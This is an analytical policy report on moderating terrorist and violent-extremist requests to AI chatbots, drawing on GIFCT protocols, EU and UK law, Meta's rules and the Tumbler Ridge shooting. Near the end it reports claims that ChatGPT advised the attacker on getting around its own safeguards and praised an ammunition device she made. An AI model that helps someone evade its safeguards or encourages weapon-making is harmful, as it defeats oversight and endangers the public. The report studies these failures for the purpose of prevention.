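The category of threats also applies well to generative AI, where a threat can appear in the output or in the request. If a user asks for an email warning a school of a bomb, the output will work as a threat as soon as someone sends it, and a refusal prevents that use of the model. If a user writes that he will attack his school on Friday and asks how to get past the front desk, the threat is in the request. A filter that checks only outputs would miss it, especially if the model gives a bland answer. GIFCT's definition requires a public posting, a condition that a provider would have to drop for private chats.

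GIFCT's "graphic violence" label is harder to apply to generated content, because GIFCT uses it for real events. A generated execution has no victim, and a short story may describe a killing in more detail than any news report. The label still makes sense when a model recreates a real attack, since the images could hurt survivors and circulate as genuine footage. In other cases, a provider's ordinary rules on gore fit better.

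Glorification, the most common label, is the hardest to apply to generated material. People often disagree about what it means, and even when they agree, a model must recognise which attacks and attackers a community reveres. In older jihadist and neo-Nazi material, names and emblems often identify them. In the True Crime Community, praise may consist of a drawing of a young man with a particular haircut, which looks like an ordinary portrait to someone who has never heard of him.

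### What a model can recognise

Models' training data probably includes material about the best-known attackers. Nikolaev and Mattheis found that about one in 2,000 documents in their sample of training text was extremist, and they regard this as a lower bound. At that rate, a collection of a billion documents would contain half a million extremist ones, though the estimate is uncertain because the sample contained so few. News coverage and court records would add more material about the attackers. A model should therefore recognise a famous killer's name or a much-quoted line from his manifesto.

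References are harder for a model to recognise when they are recent, visual or private. According to Smith and colleagues, the fandom's symbols and call-backs form a language that insiders understand. One of the young people accused of planning to copy the Southport attacker allegedly wore a similar green hoodie. It would be unreasonable to block pictures of green hoodies, and a model trained before the attack would not have learned to connect them with it. Landress says keyword lists fail because the codes keep changing and the meaning often comes from the combination of picture, caption and music.

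Giving a model context helps, as De Kock and colleagues found when they supplied example posts containing misogynist slang. A provider could similarly supply a current glossary whenever a request contains a possible coded reference. The entries could come from a shared hub proposed by ISD, where experts would track new codes. But more entries also bring more false alarms, because each new code is likely to be an ordinary word or object to nearly everyone else.

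Landress proposes looking for several features in the same item and never acting on one alone. He lists five: language that treats the future or morality as void, contempt for people in general, violence presented as spectacle, irony that lets the author deny meaning it, and closeness to the warning signs threat assessors use. Those signs include fixation on an attacker, identification with one, hints of a plan, talk of having no other way out, and practical details. He sorts content into three types depending on the combination of features.

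| Type | Typical content | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A bleak meme with no target and no admiration for killers | Leave it out of threat review |
| Stylised anti-human violence | An edit that presents suffering as entertainment, without a target or date | Look more closely at the context |
| Escalating signals | The same style with fixation on an attacker, hints of a plan, or a named place | Send it to a trained person |

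The poem would be close to the second type. It would move into the third if the user asked the chatbot to rewrite it in the first person, set it at his own school and end it with a farewell. A provider would notice that change only by looking at the whole conversation. Landress proposes his framework for public posts and plans to test it on Reddit, so nobody yet knows how reliably reviewers or models can apply it to private chats.

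A conversation is still only a small part of someone's life online. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Herberhold (2026) reports in *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'* that a review of the attacker's digital footprint revealed many behaviours associated with a path towards violence. The reviewers already knew whose footprint to examine and what that person had done, whereas an AI provider has to assess a fragment before any attack, among a great many similar fragments from people who will never hurt anyone.

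### When to offer help

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that people in a group chat have private pictures of her and will publish them unless she hurts herself on camera. Her message could set off filters for sexual content, self-harm and 764 at once. If the provider refused to answer or closed her account, it would be treating a victim as an offender. She needs to hear that she isn't to blame, that she should tell an adult she trusts, and that services exist to get such pictures removed.

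ISD recommends this kind of response for platforms because many people in these networks are both victims and perpetrators. The approach borrows from public health, where prevention begins before anyone is hurt and continues afterwards. Platforms already show helpline numbers when users search for terms related to suicide. ISD wants them to do the same for sextortion and other harms linked to nihilistic violence, with referrals to services such as Childline in Britain or the 988 Lifeline in the United States. A chatbot can make these referrals without a particular search term, and it can ask a question when the user's meaning is unclear.

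A model can refuse a request and still offer help. If the same girl, on her blackmailers' orders, asks for a message to lure another child into the chat, the model should decline to write it and keep offering her a way out. A boy who says he hates everyone at school and wants to know how the Columbine attackers got their guns should get no help with guns, but he may well need someone to ask how he is. If he names a date, a person should review the conversation.

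There is still little evidence for supportive responses. ISD cites studies in which people became better at rejecting extremist propaganda after seeing small amounts of it with an explanation of how it manipulates them, but nobody has tried the method on nihilistic subcultures. ISD also expects arguments against an ideology to fail with people who have none, and to give them something to mock. For example, arguments against white supremacy would have no effect on a fan of Dylann Roof who likes him for his haircut.

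Bans have weaknesses too. Some members of 764 keep dozens or even hundreds of spare identities, so losing a chatbot account would barely inconvenience them. A ban would probably affect a frightened child more, because the child is more likely to have only one account.

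## Discussing terrorism and promoting it

Laws and platform rules let people report on terrorism, study it and write novels about it, but not promote it. People can use the same words to discuss terrorism or to promote it, so those who apply the rules also consider who is speaking, to whom and why. An AI provider often knows none of this when a user asks its model to write something.

### The European Union's definition

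The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), usually called the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, allows a national authority to order a hosting company to remove terrorist content within an hour. Terrorist content is material that does at least one of the following:

- incites people to commit terrorist offences, for example by glorifying terrorist acts, and so creates a danger that someone may commit one
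- asks people to commit a terrorist offence or contribute to one
- asks people to take part in a terrorist group's activities
- teaches people to make or use weapons, or other methods, for the purpose of a terrorist offence
- threatens a terrorist offence

Praise for an attack meets this definition only if it also advocates terrorist offences and creates a danger that someone will commit one. The regulation's preamble is looser, since it mentions material that glorifies terrorism "including by disseminating material depicting a terrorist attack".

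The regulation exempts material that people publish for education, journalism, art, research or work against terrorism, and it protects controversial opinions in public debate. Whoever assesses the material has to establish its "true purpose" and can't rely on its label alone. In *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, an official who applies the regulation describes a video that would clearly have been terrorist content if a university hadn't posted it for teaching. Other interviewees described propagandists who present their material as journalism. One official avoids acting against educational platforms, especially familiar ones, while others stress looking at how someone shared the material as well as what it shows.

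The regulation is also limited to material that a user makes available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A group counts as public if it admits everyone who registers, but not if a person decides whom to let in. The regulation does not cover emails or private messages. It also does not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation, because the company is not making a user's material available to the public. A conversation that the user publishes through an open link is closer to what the regulation covers.

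### Two British offences

Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. Glorification counts as indirect encouragement only if readers could reasonably infer that they should copy the glorified conduct in present circumstances. The publisher must also intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about whether the statement will do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that the statement encouraged anyone. As an example of glorification, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) describes someone circulating a picture of the Christchurch attacker and calling him a "hero".

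Whether praising a terrorist act is an offence can depend on the audience. *How does the law criminalise words or actions seeking to glorify acts*, a note by barristers at 6KBW, considers someone who praises such an act to a committed opponent of jihadism. The speaker probably commits no offence, because the listener is unlikely to take the praise as a reason to copy the act.

Section 2 covers distributing terrorist publications. Forwarding one email can be enough if the sender has the necessary intention or recklessness, because the offence doesn't require a public audience. A publication can also qualify if it is useful to terrorists and its readers would understand that as its main purpose. Both offences carry up to 15 years in prison. In September 2026, a court sentenced a 24-year-old man from Kent to eight years for sharing Islamic State beheading videos and expressing support for a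 banned group, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

Unlike the EU regulation, these two sections don't list protected purposes. A journalist or novelist has to rely on the tests of encouragement and intent, or on a defence for people who did not intend to encourage terrorism. To use the defence, they must show that the statement did not express their views or have their endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances. Jonathan Hall, who was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation when the explanation appeared in June 2026, knew of no reported case in which the defence had arisen. The government had asked him to review section 1. The reviewer's *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how the offence should work online.

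### Meta's rules and the Oversight Board

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which covers terrorists and other violent groups, defines glorification more concretely than either law. A user glorifies a banned group by claiming that its violence was justified, celebrating the violence as an achievement, or expressing a wish to join. Support includes raising money, recruiting, and passing on the group's official statements. Quoting a group directly counts as support unless the user adds a caption that condemns the group, discusses it neutrally, or reports news.

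Meta allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, and sometimes satire. It doesn't ban peaceful campaigning for a political goal that a banned group shares. Users must make their intent clear, or Meta removes the post by default. For example, it can remove an uncaptioned photograph of a banned leader.

The Oversight Board has repeatedly found that Meta applied such rules too broadly. An Urdu-language newspaper posted a report that the Taliban planned to reopen schools to women and girls, and Meta removed it as praise. The Board reversed the decision because reporting a group's announcement isn't praise. In another case, a user shared a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The Board restored the post because its context showed that the user was commenting on American politics, not endorsing Nazism.

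The Oversight Board's most detailed ruling on a single word is *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024. Meta had treated the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever people used it for someone on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta told the Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase. But *shaheed* can also describe a victim of war or disaster, and it is also a first name and surname. Under its rule, Meta could remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road if the road was named after a man on the list and its name included *shaheed*.

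The Board recommended removing such a reference only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up. Meta doubted that moderators could reliably recognise neutral discussion beside a photograph of a man with a gun. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) records that the company agreed to adopt the recommendation in full after testing the three signals on real posts.

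*Shaheed*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, criticised the change for loosening the rule against glorifying violence. The Board accepted that the word sometimes expresses approval of terrorists, but thought the blanket ban did more harm to free expression. Researchers had reviewed more than 12,000 public posts containing the word from after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and only two supported Hamas. That sample probably understates support because it excludes posts Meta had already removed. Still, Meta reported no change in how people used the word during the conflict.

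### Is "glorification" too vague?

UN human rights experts have long criticised laws against glorifying terrorism. In 2005 the UN's expert on free expression and two regional counterparts declared that states should punish speech only if it is a direct and intentional call for terrorism and makes an attack more likely. A later UN expert on counterterrorism required a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting an attack. Someone who calls the Christchurch attacker a hero in front of 30 followers would probably not be a criminal under either test, but might be under British law. Human Rights Watch objects that the British offence is vague, covers recklessness and doesn't require a causal link between the speech and actual encouragement.

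Three UN experts raised similar concerns in 2018 about the draft EU regulation, which they feared would cover lawful content. The EU then tied its definition more closely to criminal law, but people who work with it still find it unclear. The 62 officials, company staff and outside experts FRA interviewed considered glorification the hardest part to interpret. Most of the officials wanted a clearer definition. Some said their countries' laws contain no concept of glorification, so they wouldn't know how to apply it.

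Other officials replied that the vague wording makes them more cautious, and that they issue removal orders only in clear cases that would survive in court. "We do not act against political opinions," one said. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the restraint of current officials. A less careful official could apply the same wording to environmental activists, as some of the outside experts fear.

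The Oversight Board makes a better argument for companies. Removing a post is not equivalent to imprisoning its author, so a company may set stricter rules than a state could justify, provided that it explains them. The argument is even stronger for an AI provider, because a user who can't get an essay from a chatbot is still free to write it. But the word is no clearer when a model has to apply it. Some of FRA's interviewees would prefer a much narrower rule that covers only content that is objectionable in any context, such as images of beheadings. A moderator could apply that rule consistently, but it would cover almost no text.

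### What a chatbot can tell about context

These rules rely on five main cues besides the wording itself. The European Court of Human Rights uses several of them, including the speaker's position and the likely impact, when it judges whether speech defends terrorism.

| Cue | How the rules use it | What a chatbot has |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The EU treats a producer's presence on its terrorist list as an important factor | An account, often with no verified identity |
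| Audience | Section 1 of the British act requires members of the public | One known reader, and perhaps many unknown ones later |
| Stated purpose | The EU looks for the true purpose; Meta requires clear intent | Whatever the user types |
| Surrounding text | A caption can turn a prohibited quotation into permitted reporting | The conversation, which the user can leave behind |
| Likely effect | The EU requires a danger of further offences | Some signs of the effect on the user, none of the effect on later readers |

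Nearly identical words can be treated differently depending on who says them and which group they support. In British law, marchers who chanted in support of Hamas after October 2023 risked prosecution for supporting a banned group. Hall (2025) points out in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that this offence did not cover a chant in support of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, because Britain had never banned them. A model can apply this distinction because the request names the group, but it usually can't tell whether the person asking belongs to that group.

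A stated purpose is much weaker evidence when moderating a chatbot's outputs than when moderating published content. An official can check a newspaper's claim that it published a video as news against its other articles, but when a chatbot user claims to be a journalist, the provider has only the claim, which a recruiter could also make. The claim still has some value because a false one may be inconsistent with the rest of the conversation. For example, if a user who claims to be a history teacher asks for the text without dates or sources, in a format that fits a sticker, the model has reason to doubt the claim.

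Copying Meta's default would make matters worse. A company that refused every request with an unclear purpose would turn away most ordinary users, because they rarely explain why they want to know something. People who had learned that they needed a convincing explanation would be among the most likely to give one.

Text surrounding an output is lost when a user copies only the output. A chatbot might introduce a speech with two paragraphs on why its argument is wrong, but the user can post the speech alone. The speech would keep its wording and any context the model wrote into it. The Board's three signals of violence would therefore transfer fairly well, because a reference to a weapon or an attack stays in the text whoever posts it.

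### Eight requests about one bombing

Suppose a member of a neo-Nazi group bombs a railway station, kills nine people and leaves a 40-page manifesto in German. Britain has banned the group, the EU has put it on its terrorist list, and Meta has listed both the group and the attack. Eight people then ask a chatbot for help.

A user might ask a chatbot for a history of a terrorist bombing. Meta would treat that history as neutral discussion if the user posted it, and the EU's exemption for education would normally cover it. A refusal might also send the user to the account given by the group responsible. But a thorough history could explain how the bomber built the device and got it past the guards. The provider should therefore base its decision on how much practical detail the answer would give, and it can leave that detail out while answering the rest of the request.

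A journalist asks for a summary of an attacker's rambling 40-page manifesto. Meta bans an attacker's own material about a listed attack, but a summary that reports his claims without approving of them counts as neutral discussion. Such a summary can spare people from finding and reading the original. A bad one, however, could be better propaganda than the manifesto because it would condense his argument into one clear page. The difference is whether the summary consistently attributes the claims to him. It should do so in every paragraph and correct his factual errors where they occur, so that a paragraph copied on its own still reads as a report.

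Translation is harder because a faithful translation keeps the attacker's voice. An English version posted without a caption would break Meta's rules, and a British user who sent it to a sympathiser could commit a crime under section 2. Yet moderators, courts and reporters need to know what such texts mean. Translating a disputed paragraph meets most of that need, while a polished translation of the whole manifesto would give the group something to distribute to people who don't read German. The provider can decide mainly by length and completeness, and would have less reason to refuse if an English version were already easy to find. The model also needs to choose words carefully, because translating the Arabic *shaheed* as "martyr", for instance, can turn a conventional description into praise.

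The fourth user is building a classifier and wants 500 posts in the style of the group's supporters. Platforms have no close equivalent to this request. Meta would remove the examples if someone posted them without explanation, but a research team would normally keep them in a private dataset. Generated posts could help train classifiers in languages with few real examples, although Riabi and colleagues found that such posts can be stereotyped. The same 500 posts could also be used unchanged as a propaganda campaign, and nothing in them would show that they were meant for research. The decision should depend on whether the provider has verified the user outside the chat, for example through a contract with a university. If it hasn't, it can still help with labels, test design or descriptions of the group's themes.

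A novelist might ask a model to write a bomber's speech to his followers on the night before an attack. The EU's exemption covers art, while the exceptions in Meta's policy don't mention fiction apart from satire. The Oversight Board has given artists more latitude than Meta's wording suggests. In 2022 it overturned removals of drill rap that London's police had reported as threatening, partly because Meta had given too little weight to the music's artistic nature. A novel about a fanatic may need him to be persuasive, but a persuasive speech can also influence people who read it outside the novel. The model's decision should therefore depend on how closely the speech is tied to the story. The model could write a scene in which a frightened listener interrupts, the bomber contradicts himself and his appeal depends on earlier events in the plot. It has more reason to decline a self-contained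 address on behalf of a real group.

The sixth user, a youth worker, asks the chatbot to play a recruiter so that she can practise responding, which could prepare her for a real conversation. Recruiting for the group on Facebook would count as material support, but nobody in this exercise is trying to recruit her. If the user were a lonely 15-year-old who liked what the recruiter said, the chatbot would be doing what a recruiter does, adapting each argument to his replies. Hall considers radicalisation by chatbots the most difficult terrorism problem that generative AI raises. The effect on the user matters most here. A model can keep the exercise short, stop regularly to explain the recruiter's tactics, and end it if the user begins to agree.

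If a student asks for a persuasive essay, the right response depends on what the essay would argue. An essay for less immigration shares a political aim with the group but calls only for a change in the law, and Meta allows such peaceful advocacy. An essay arguing that the bombing was justified is glorification under Meta's definition. It may also break British law, depending partly on whether readers would conclude that they should copy the bomber. Students do study arguments for political violence, and a model can explain how the group defends the attack and how its critics respond. That explanation serves the student nearly as well as an essay written from the bomber's side and is much less useful to the group.

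The last user wants a slogan praising the bomber, short enough for a sticker. Meta would remove it, and publishing it could be a crime in Britain. The obvious use is to post it, and there is little reason to write it for anything else, since a researcher could study the slogans the group already uses and a novelist could invent graffiti without the real bomber's name. The model should refuse, mainly because a slogan can promote terrorism without any surrounding context.

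### Purpose, voice and use outside the chat

The table compares three simple rules a provider could apply to these requests. The provider could accept any request for which the user states a respectable purpose. It could refuse any text written in the voice of a supporter of the attack. Or it could consider how useful the output would be to the group if someone copied it out of the chat and posted it without the rest of the conversation. The first column assumes that every user states a respectable purpose.

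| Request | Stated purpose | Voice | Usefulness outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Generate | Generate | Generate |
| Summary | Generate | Generate if it attributes the claims | Generate if every part attributes the claims |
| Translation | Generate | Refuse | Generate short passages |
| Training data | Generate | Refuse | Refuse |
| Villain's speech | Generate | Refuse | Generate a scene, but not a self-contained speech |
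| Role-play as a recruiter | Generate | Refuse | Mostly generate |
| Essay justifying the bombing | Generate | Refuse | Refuse |
| Slogan | Generate | Refuse | Refuse |

Judging requests by stated purpose alone allows everything, including the slogan if the user says it is for a museum display.

The voice test is much easier for a model to apply because the evidence is in the text. But a model using it would refuse to translate for the moderator, write the novelist's villain or help the youth worker practise. The test can also miss material that promotes terrorism without being written in a supporter's voice. For example, a history that is neutral in tone could describe the bomber's courage at length and leave out the people he killed.

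Judging outputs by their usefulness outside the chat gives the most sensible answers overall, but the wrong one for the role-play. A transcript full of the user's hesitations makes poor propaganda, so this rule would mostly allow the conversation, even with the 15-year-old. A provider that adopts the rule therefore needs to monitor effects on the user separately.

Users can edit context out of a model's output. They can delete the frightened listener from the novelist's scene or remove "he claims" from the summary, and another model could do either in seconds. Such context won't stop a determined propagandist. It mainly makes a difference with people who post an answer unchanged and readers who later come across a fragment. A determined propagandist can also use the group's existing material or an open-weight model, so the provider's refusal may not prevent much harm. That makes it important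 to consider how refusals affect legitimate users. Refusing the slogan would barely affect them, but refusing all translation would seriously hinder moderators and reporters.

If a user posts a chatbot's output on Facebook, Meta can see the account, the caption and the audience, which the chatbot's developer could not. This is a reason for the developer to be more lenient in borderline cases, but it is a weaker reason if the user sends the output through a private messaging service, where a moderator may never see it.

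Purpose still matters when the provider can verify it. The provider could check accounts in advance, then give a university team the 500 training examples or a court translator the whole manifesto. Freelance reporters and independent researchers may find it harder to pass those checks than staff at well-known institutions. The checks could also be biased against applicants because of their name or the language they write in. One expert told FRA that some academics who study terrorism may be more likely than others to have their work removed for these reasons.

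## Crisis protocols after an attack

Companies need time to decide whether a text reports on terrorism or promotes it, and they have very little after an attack. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook, the broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking about 1.2 million of them at upload.

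### Three protocols from one livestream

Companies and governments responded to the Christchurch attack with three procedures. One was the Content Incident Protocol, which GIFCT modelled on its members' response to the attack. A declaration by GIFCT's Operating Board, on which member companies sit, allowed members to share hashes of the attacker's video and keep each other informed, according to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*. GIFCT used the protocol in October 2019, when a man live-streamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. GIFCT later added two more types of activation, then replaced all three types in 2025, according to its *The Incident Response Framework*.

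In May 2019, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies. Its crisis protocol is meant to help governments, companies and civil society groups share information. The EU Crisis Protocol, which is also voluntary, followed in October 2019. It connects national authorities with companies through Europol, the EU's police agency, when terrorist material threatens to spread quickly across borders.

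The three protocols overlap because many of the same companies take part. Police may be the first to learn of an attack, but the footage may reach a platform before it reaches them. When GIFCT activates its procedure for an attacker's footage, it notifies the government of the affected country, which can then use its own channels. None of the protocols requires a company to remove anything. In the EU, that requirement comes from removal orders under the Terrorist Content Online Regulation.

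### The framework since September 2025

GIFCT's Incident Response Framework (IRF) now has three types of activation, which GIFCT (2025) matched to different kinds of online activity around an attack, not to levels of severity.

| Activation | Trigger | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | Footage or other content that the attacker or an accomplice made is circulating online | The Operating Board approves activation; GIFCT alerts members and the affected government; members share hashes | GIFCT considers the time since the attack and members' reports of new uploads, then holds debriefs |
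| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but made no media as part of the attack | Members share information about the attacker's online activity and tactics | No published test |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | GIFCT supports members as the facts emerge | It can become another type of activation; otherwise there is no published test |

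GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) describes one case from start to finish. On 16 December 2025 an attacker live-streamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow. Members were already exchanging information when GIFCT activated a Perpetrator Content Incident at 8:32 a.m. US Eastern time. It alerted all its members, the Russian government and its own advisory committee, shared open-source information about the attacker, and let members add hashes of the footage. It closed the incident after about 31 hours, though members could still add hashes.

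Members added about 6,681 "visually distinct items" in that time. GIFCT later counted 6,652 hashes under the Odintsovo label at the end of the year. Members often make several hashes of one item, so the first figure was probably a count of hashes too. The response to an attack in Schongau, Germany, in July 2026 followed the same steps but lasted 23 hours and produced about four items, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). GIFCT announced the Schongau activation within eight minutes but took more than six hours to announce the one for Odintsovo.

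In 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted each other to 113 incidents of offline violence, and GIFCT activated the framework for 14 of them. Eight of the 14 were in the United States. Only two, Odintsovo and a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, involved sharing hashes of an attacker's footage. GIFCT's running list, *Incident Response Activity*, shows 28 activations in 2026 up to 10 November, including ten Perpetrator Content Incidents.

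The revised framework covers a wider range of events, which may explain part of that increase. The wider range is a weaker explanation for the increase in attackers' footage, which the old framework also covered. GIFCT had enabled hash-sharing for only 13 attacks between 2019 and the end of 2025.

Each of those 13 attacks has its own incident label in the hash database. The 2022 murder of a tailor in Udaipur, India, has 119,764 hashes, Christchurch has 90,772, and a 2023 shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, has three. Four attacks account for about 95% of all the hashes with incident labels. The counts depend on how many altered versions people upload, how many of these versions members find, and how many hashes members make from each one. They don't reflect the death toll, since one man died in Udaipur and five people were murdered in Louisville. The Louisville count could be low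 because hardly anyone reposted the video, or because members didn't record most of the copies.

### What an activation should change at an AI company

GIFCT sends its alerts to all its members, including Anthropic, but its published steps mostly concern companies that host content. Its AI working group has begun to address this gap. GIFCT plans a members' portal with a dataset tagged according to its Incident Response Framework, and ways for companies to share threat indicators during an incident.

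After an attack, a generative AI company would need to stop its models from recreating it. A generated video of a shooting is not the shooter's own footage, so it falls outside the incident label, and its hash is unlikely to match anything. But the alert may include the location of the attack and a description of the footage. The company can use these details to temporarily instruct its image and video models to decline realistic pictures of the attack, its victims or the view from the attacker's camera. Users could still get maps, memorial drawings and written accounts. If the company had access to the hash database, it could also catch a user who uploaded a frame of the real video and asked the model to animate it.

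The instruction should stay in place after the activation ends. GIFCT decides when to close a Perpetrator Content Incident partly by how often people are still uploading the original footage, which is a poor measure of demand for imitations. It closed the two incidents described above within a day and a half, but people were still making videos of Zahran Hashim as a DJ seven years after his attack.

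Requests about a manifesto can arrive before anyone has confirmed who wrote it. If a user pastes in 30 pages and asks for a summary, the model can attribute the claims to "the document" until police or another reliable source identifies the author. It should refuse to write a manifesto for an attacker who hasn't left one, because people looking for a motive could easily mistake it for a real one. Refusing all summaries would be a mistake, since early reports can badly misdescribe what an attacker believed, as they did after the San Diego mosque shooting. A careful summary on the first day could have corrected those reports.

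The attack may also be missing from a model's training data. If the model relies on that data, its answer to a frightened user may deny that an attack took place, or describe an earlier one in the same city. If it searches the web, it may repeat a rumour. After the Southport murders in 2024, a false name for the attacker spread online within hours, and riots followed. The company could supply the model with a short, dated note of what officials have confirmed, and update the note as the facts change. Until the note is available, the model's answers should make clear that reports are still unclear and avoid naming a suspect.

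An overly cautious filter can also cause problems after a shooting, because many people will ask about it at once. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) recognises that people ask about violence in the news or express fear and anger about it. OpenAI aims to answer neutral questions while leaving out details that would help someone carry out an attack.

Finally, the company should check whether the attacker used its service. The closest match is a Digital Footprint Incident, which concerns an attacker's online presence and can bring together usernames from several platforms. The company can search for accounts under those names, preserve the records and look for associates who may be planning another attack. It needs to confirm an identity before giving anything to the police, because names that circulate on the first day are sometimes wrong and many people share a name with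 an attacker.

### False footage

Generated footage makes these responses harder because a Perpetrator Content Incident depends on who made the content. Suppose two clips of a shooting appear within ten minutes of each other, one from the gunman's phone and the other from a video model. If a member adds a hash of the false clip under the incident label, other companies' reviewers will see a match and may assume the clip is genuine. If members wait until they are sure, the real clip has more time to spread. People may also dismiss genuine footage as AI-made, including footage that police or human rights groups need as evidence.

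GIFCT's 2024 review of its incident response found widespread concern about a potential rise in AI-generated content around terrorist attacks, according to a summary of the review. This concern informed the discussions about updating the framework, although none of the three new activation types is specifically for synthetic material. An Incident Advisory could cover the confusion such material causes, but only a Perpetrator Content Incident allows members to share hashes of attack footage, and a fake made by someone unconnected to the attack would not qualify.

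A separate label for confirmed fakes would let members find copies without confusing them with the attacker's footage, and each company could decide whether to remove a fake or attach a warning. AI providers could help confirm a fake sooner by searching their records for the clip.

### Attackers who used chatbots

GIFCT lists four attacks in 2025 that reportedly involved AI in planning or developing ideas: New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT in his planning. The FBI said the suspects in the May bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program. The 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at their school in Pirkkala reportedly also used AI for writing.

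New Orleans fits less well because the news report GIFCT cites for that attack has a headline about the attacker's smart glasses, which differ from a chatbot that helps plan an attack. GIFCT activated the IRF for New Orleans, Palm Springs and Pirkkala but not for Las Vegas.

Tech Against Terrorism has counted over 30 cases, while the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism has counted at least eleven plots in Europe and North America. The two organisations may have used different definitions, regions or periods. Neither count measures how many attacks would have failed without AI, since an attacker may have asked a chatbot for something that was easy to find elsewhere. In some cases, AI companies held records of an attacker's thinking from before the attack, which raises the question of when companies should tell the police.

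### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, when it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without referring her to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

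OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

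Accounts differ on what happened inside OpenAI. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante) reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia makes a stronger allegation, which no court has tested, that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

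The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but the police would have needed grounds to act on conversations from eight months before the shooting, and the effect of whatever they did would have had to last until February.

ChatGPT's answers may matter as much as OpenAI's silence. The magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she made. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that most of the conversations be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded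 to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

If those reports are accurate, a referral was only one of several chances to intervene. The chatbot could have refused to help and encouraged her to talk to someone, and OpenAI could have found the second account sooner.

### How OpenAI decides to alert the police

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists flag suspicious activity. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or send it for further review. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but it discloses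 most bans for violence only to the user.

The main change is that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account under the new criteria. But she wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work preceded the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria, though such a review might have found Van Rootselaar's account.

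In February 2026, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems and direct users to local helplines. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

These measures are voluntary. Giansante argues that Canada should set enforceable reporting rules, since banks must report suspected terrorist financing and health professionals have a duty to report patients who pose a serious threat. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require crisis protocols for chatbot conversations about violence, self-harm or suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

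A reporting duty also risks producing too many reports, as the comparison with banks shows. American banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, partly because failing to report can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary report usually has little consequence for them. An AI company in the same position would probably report many harmless users to the police, such as worried teenagers and crime writers.

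### Privacy objections

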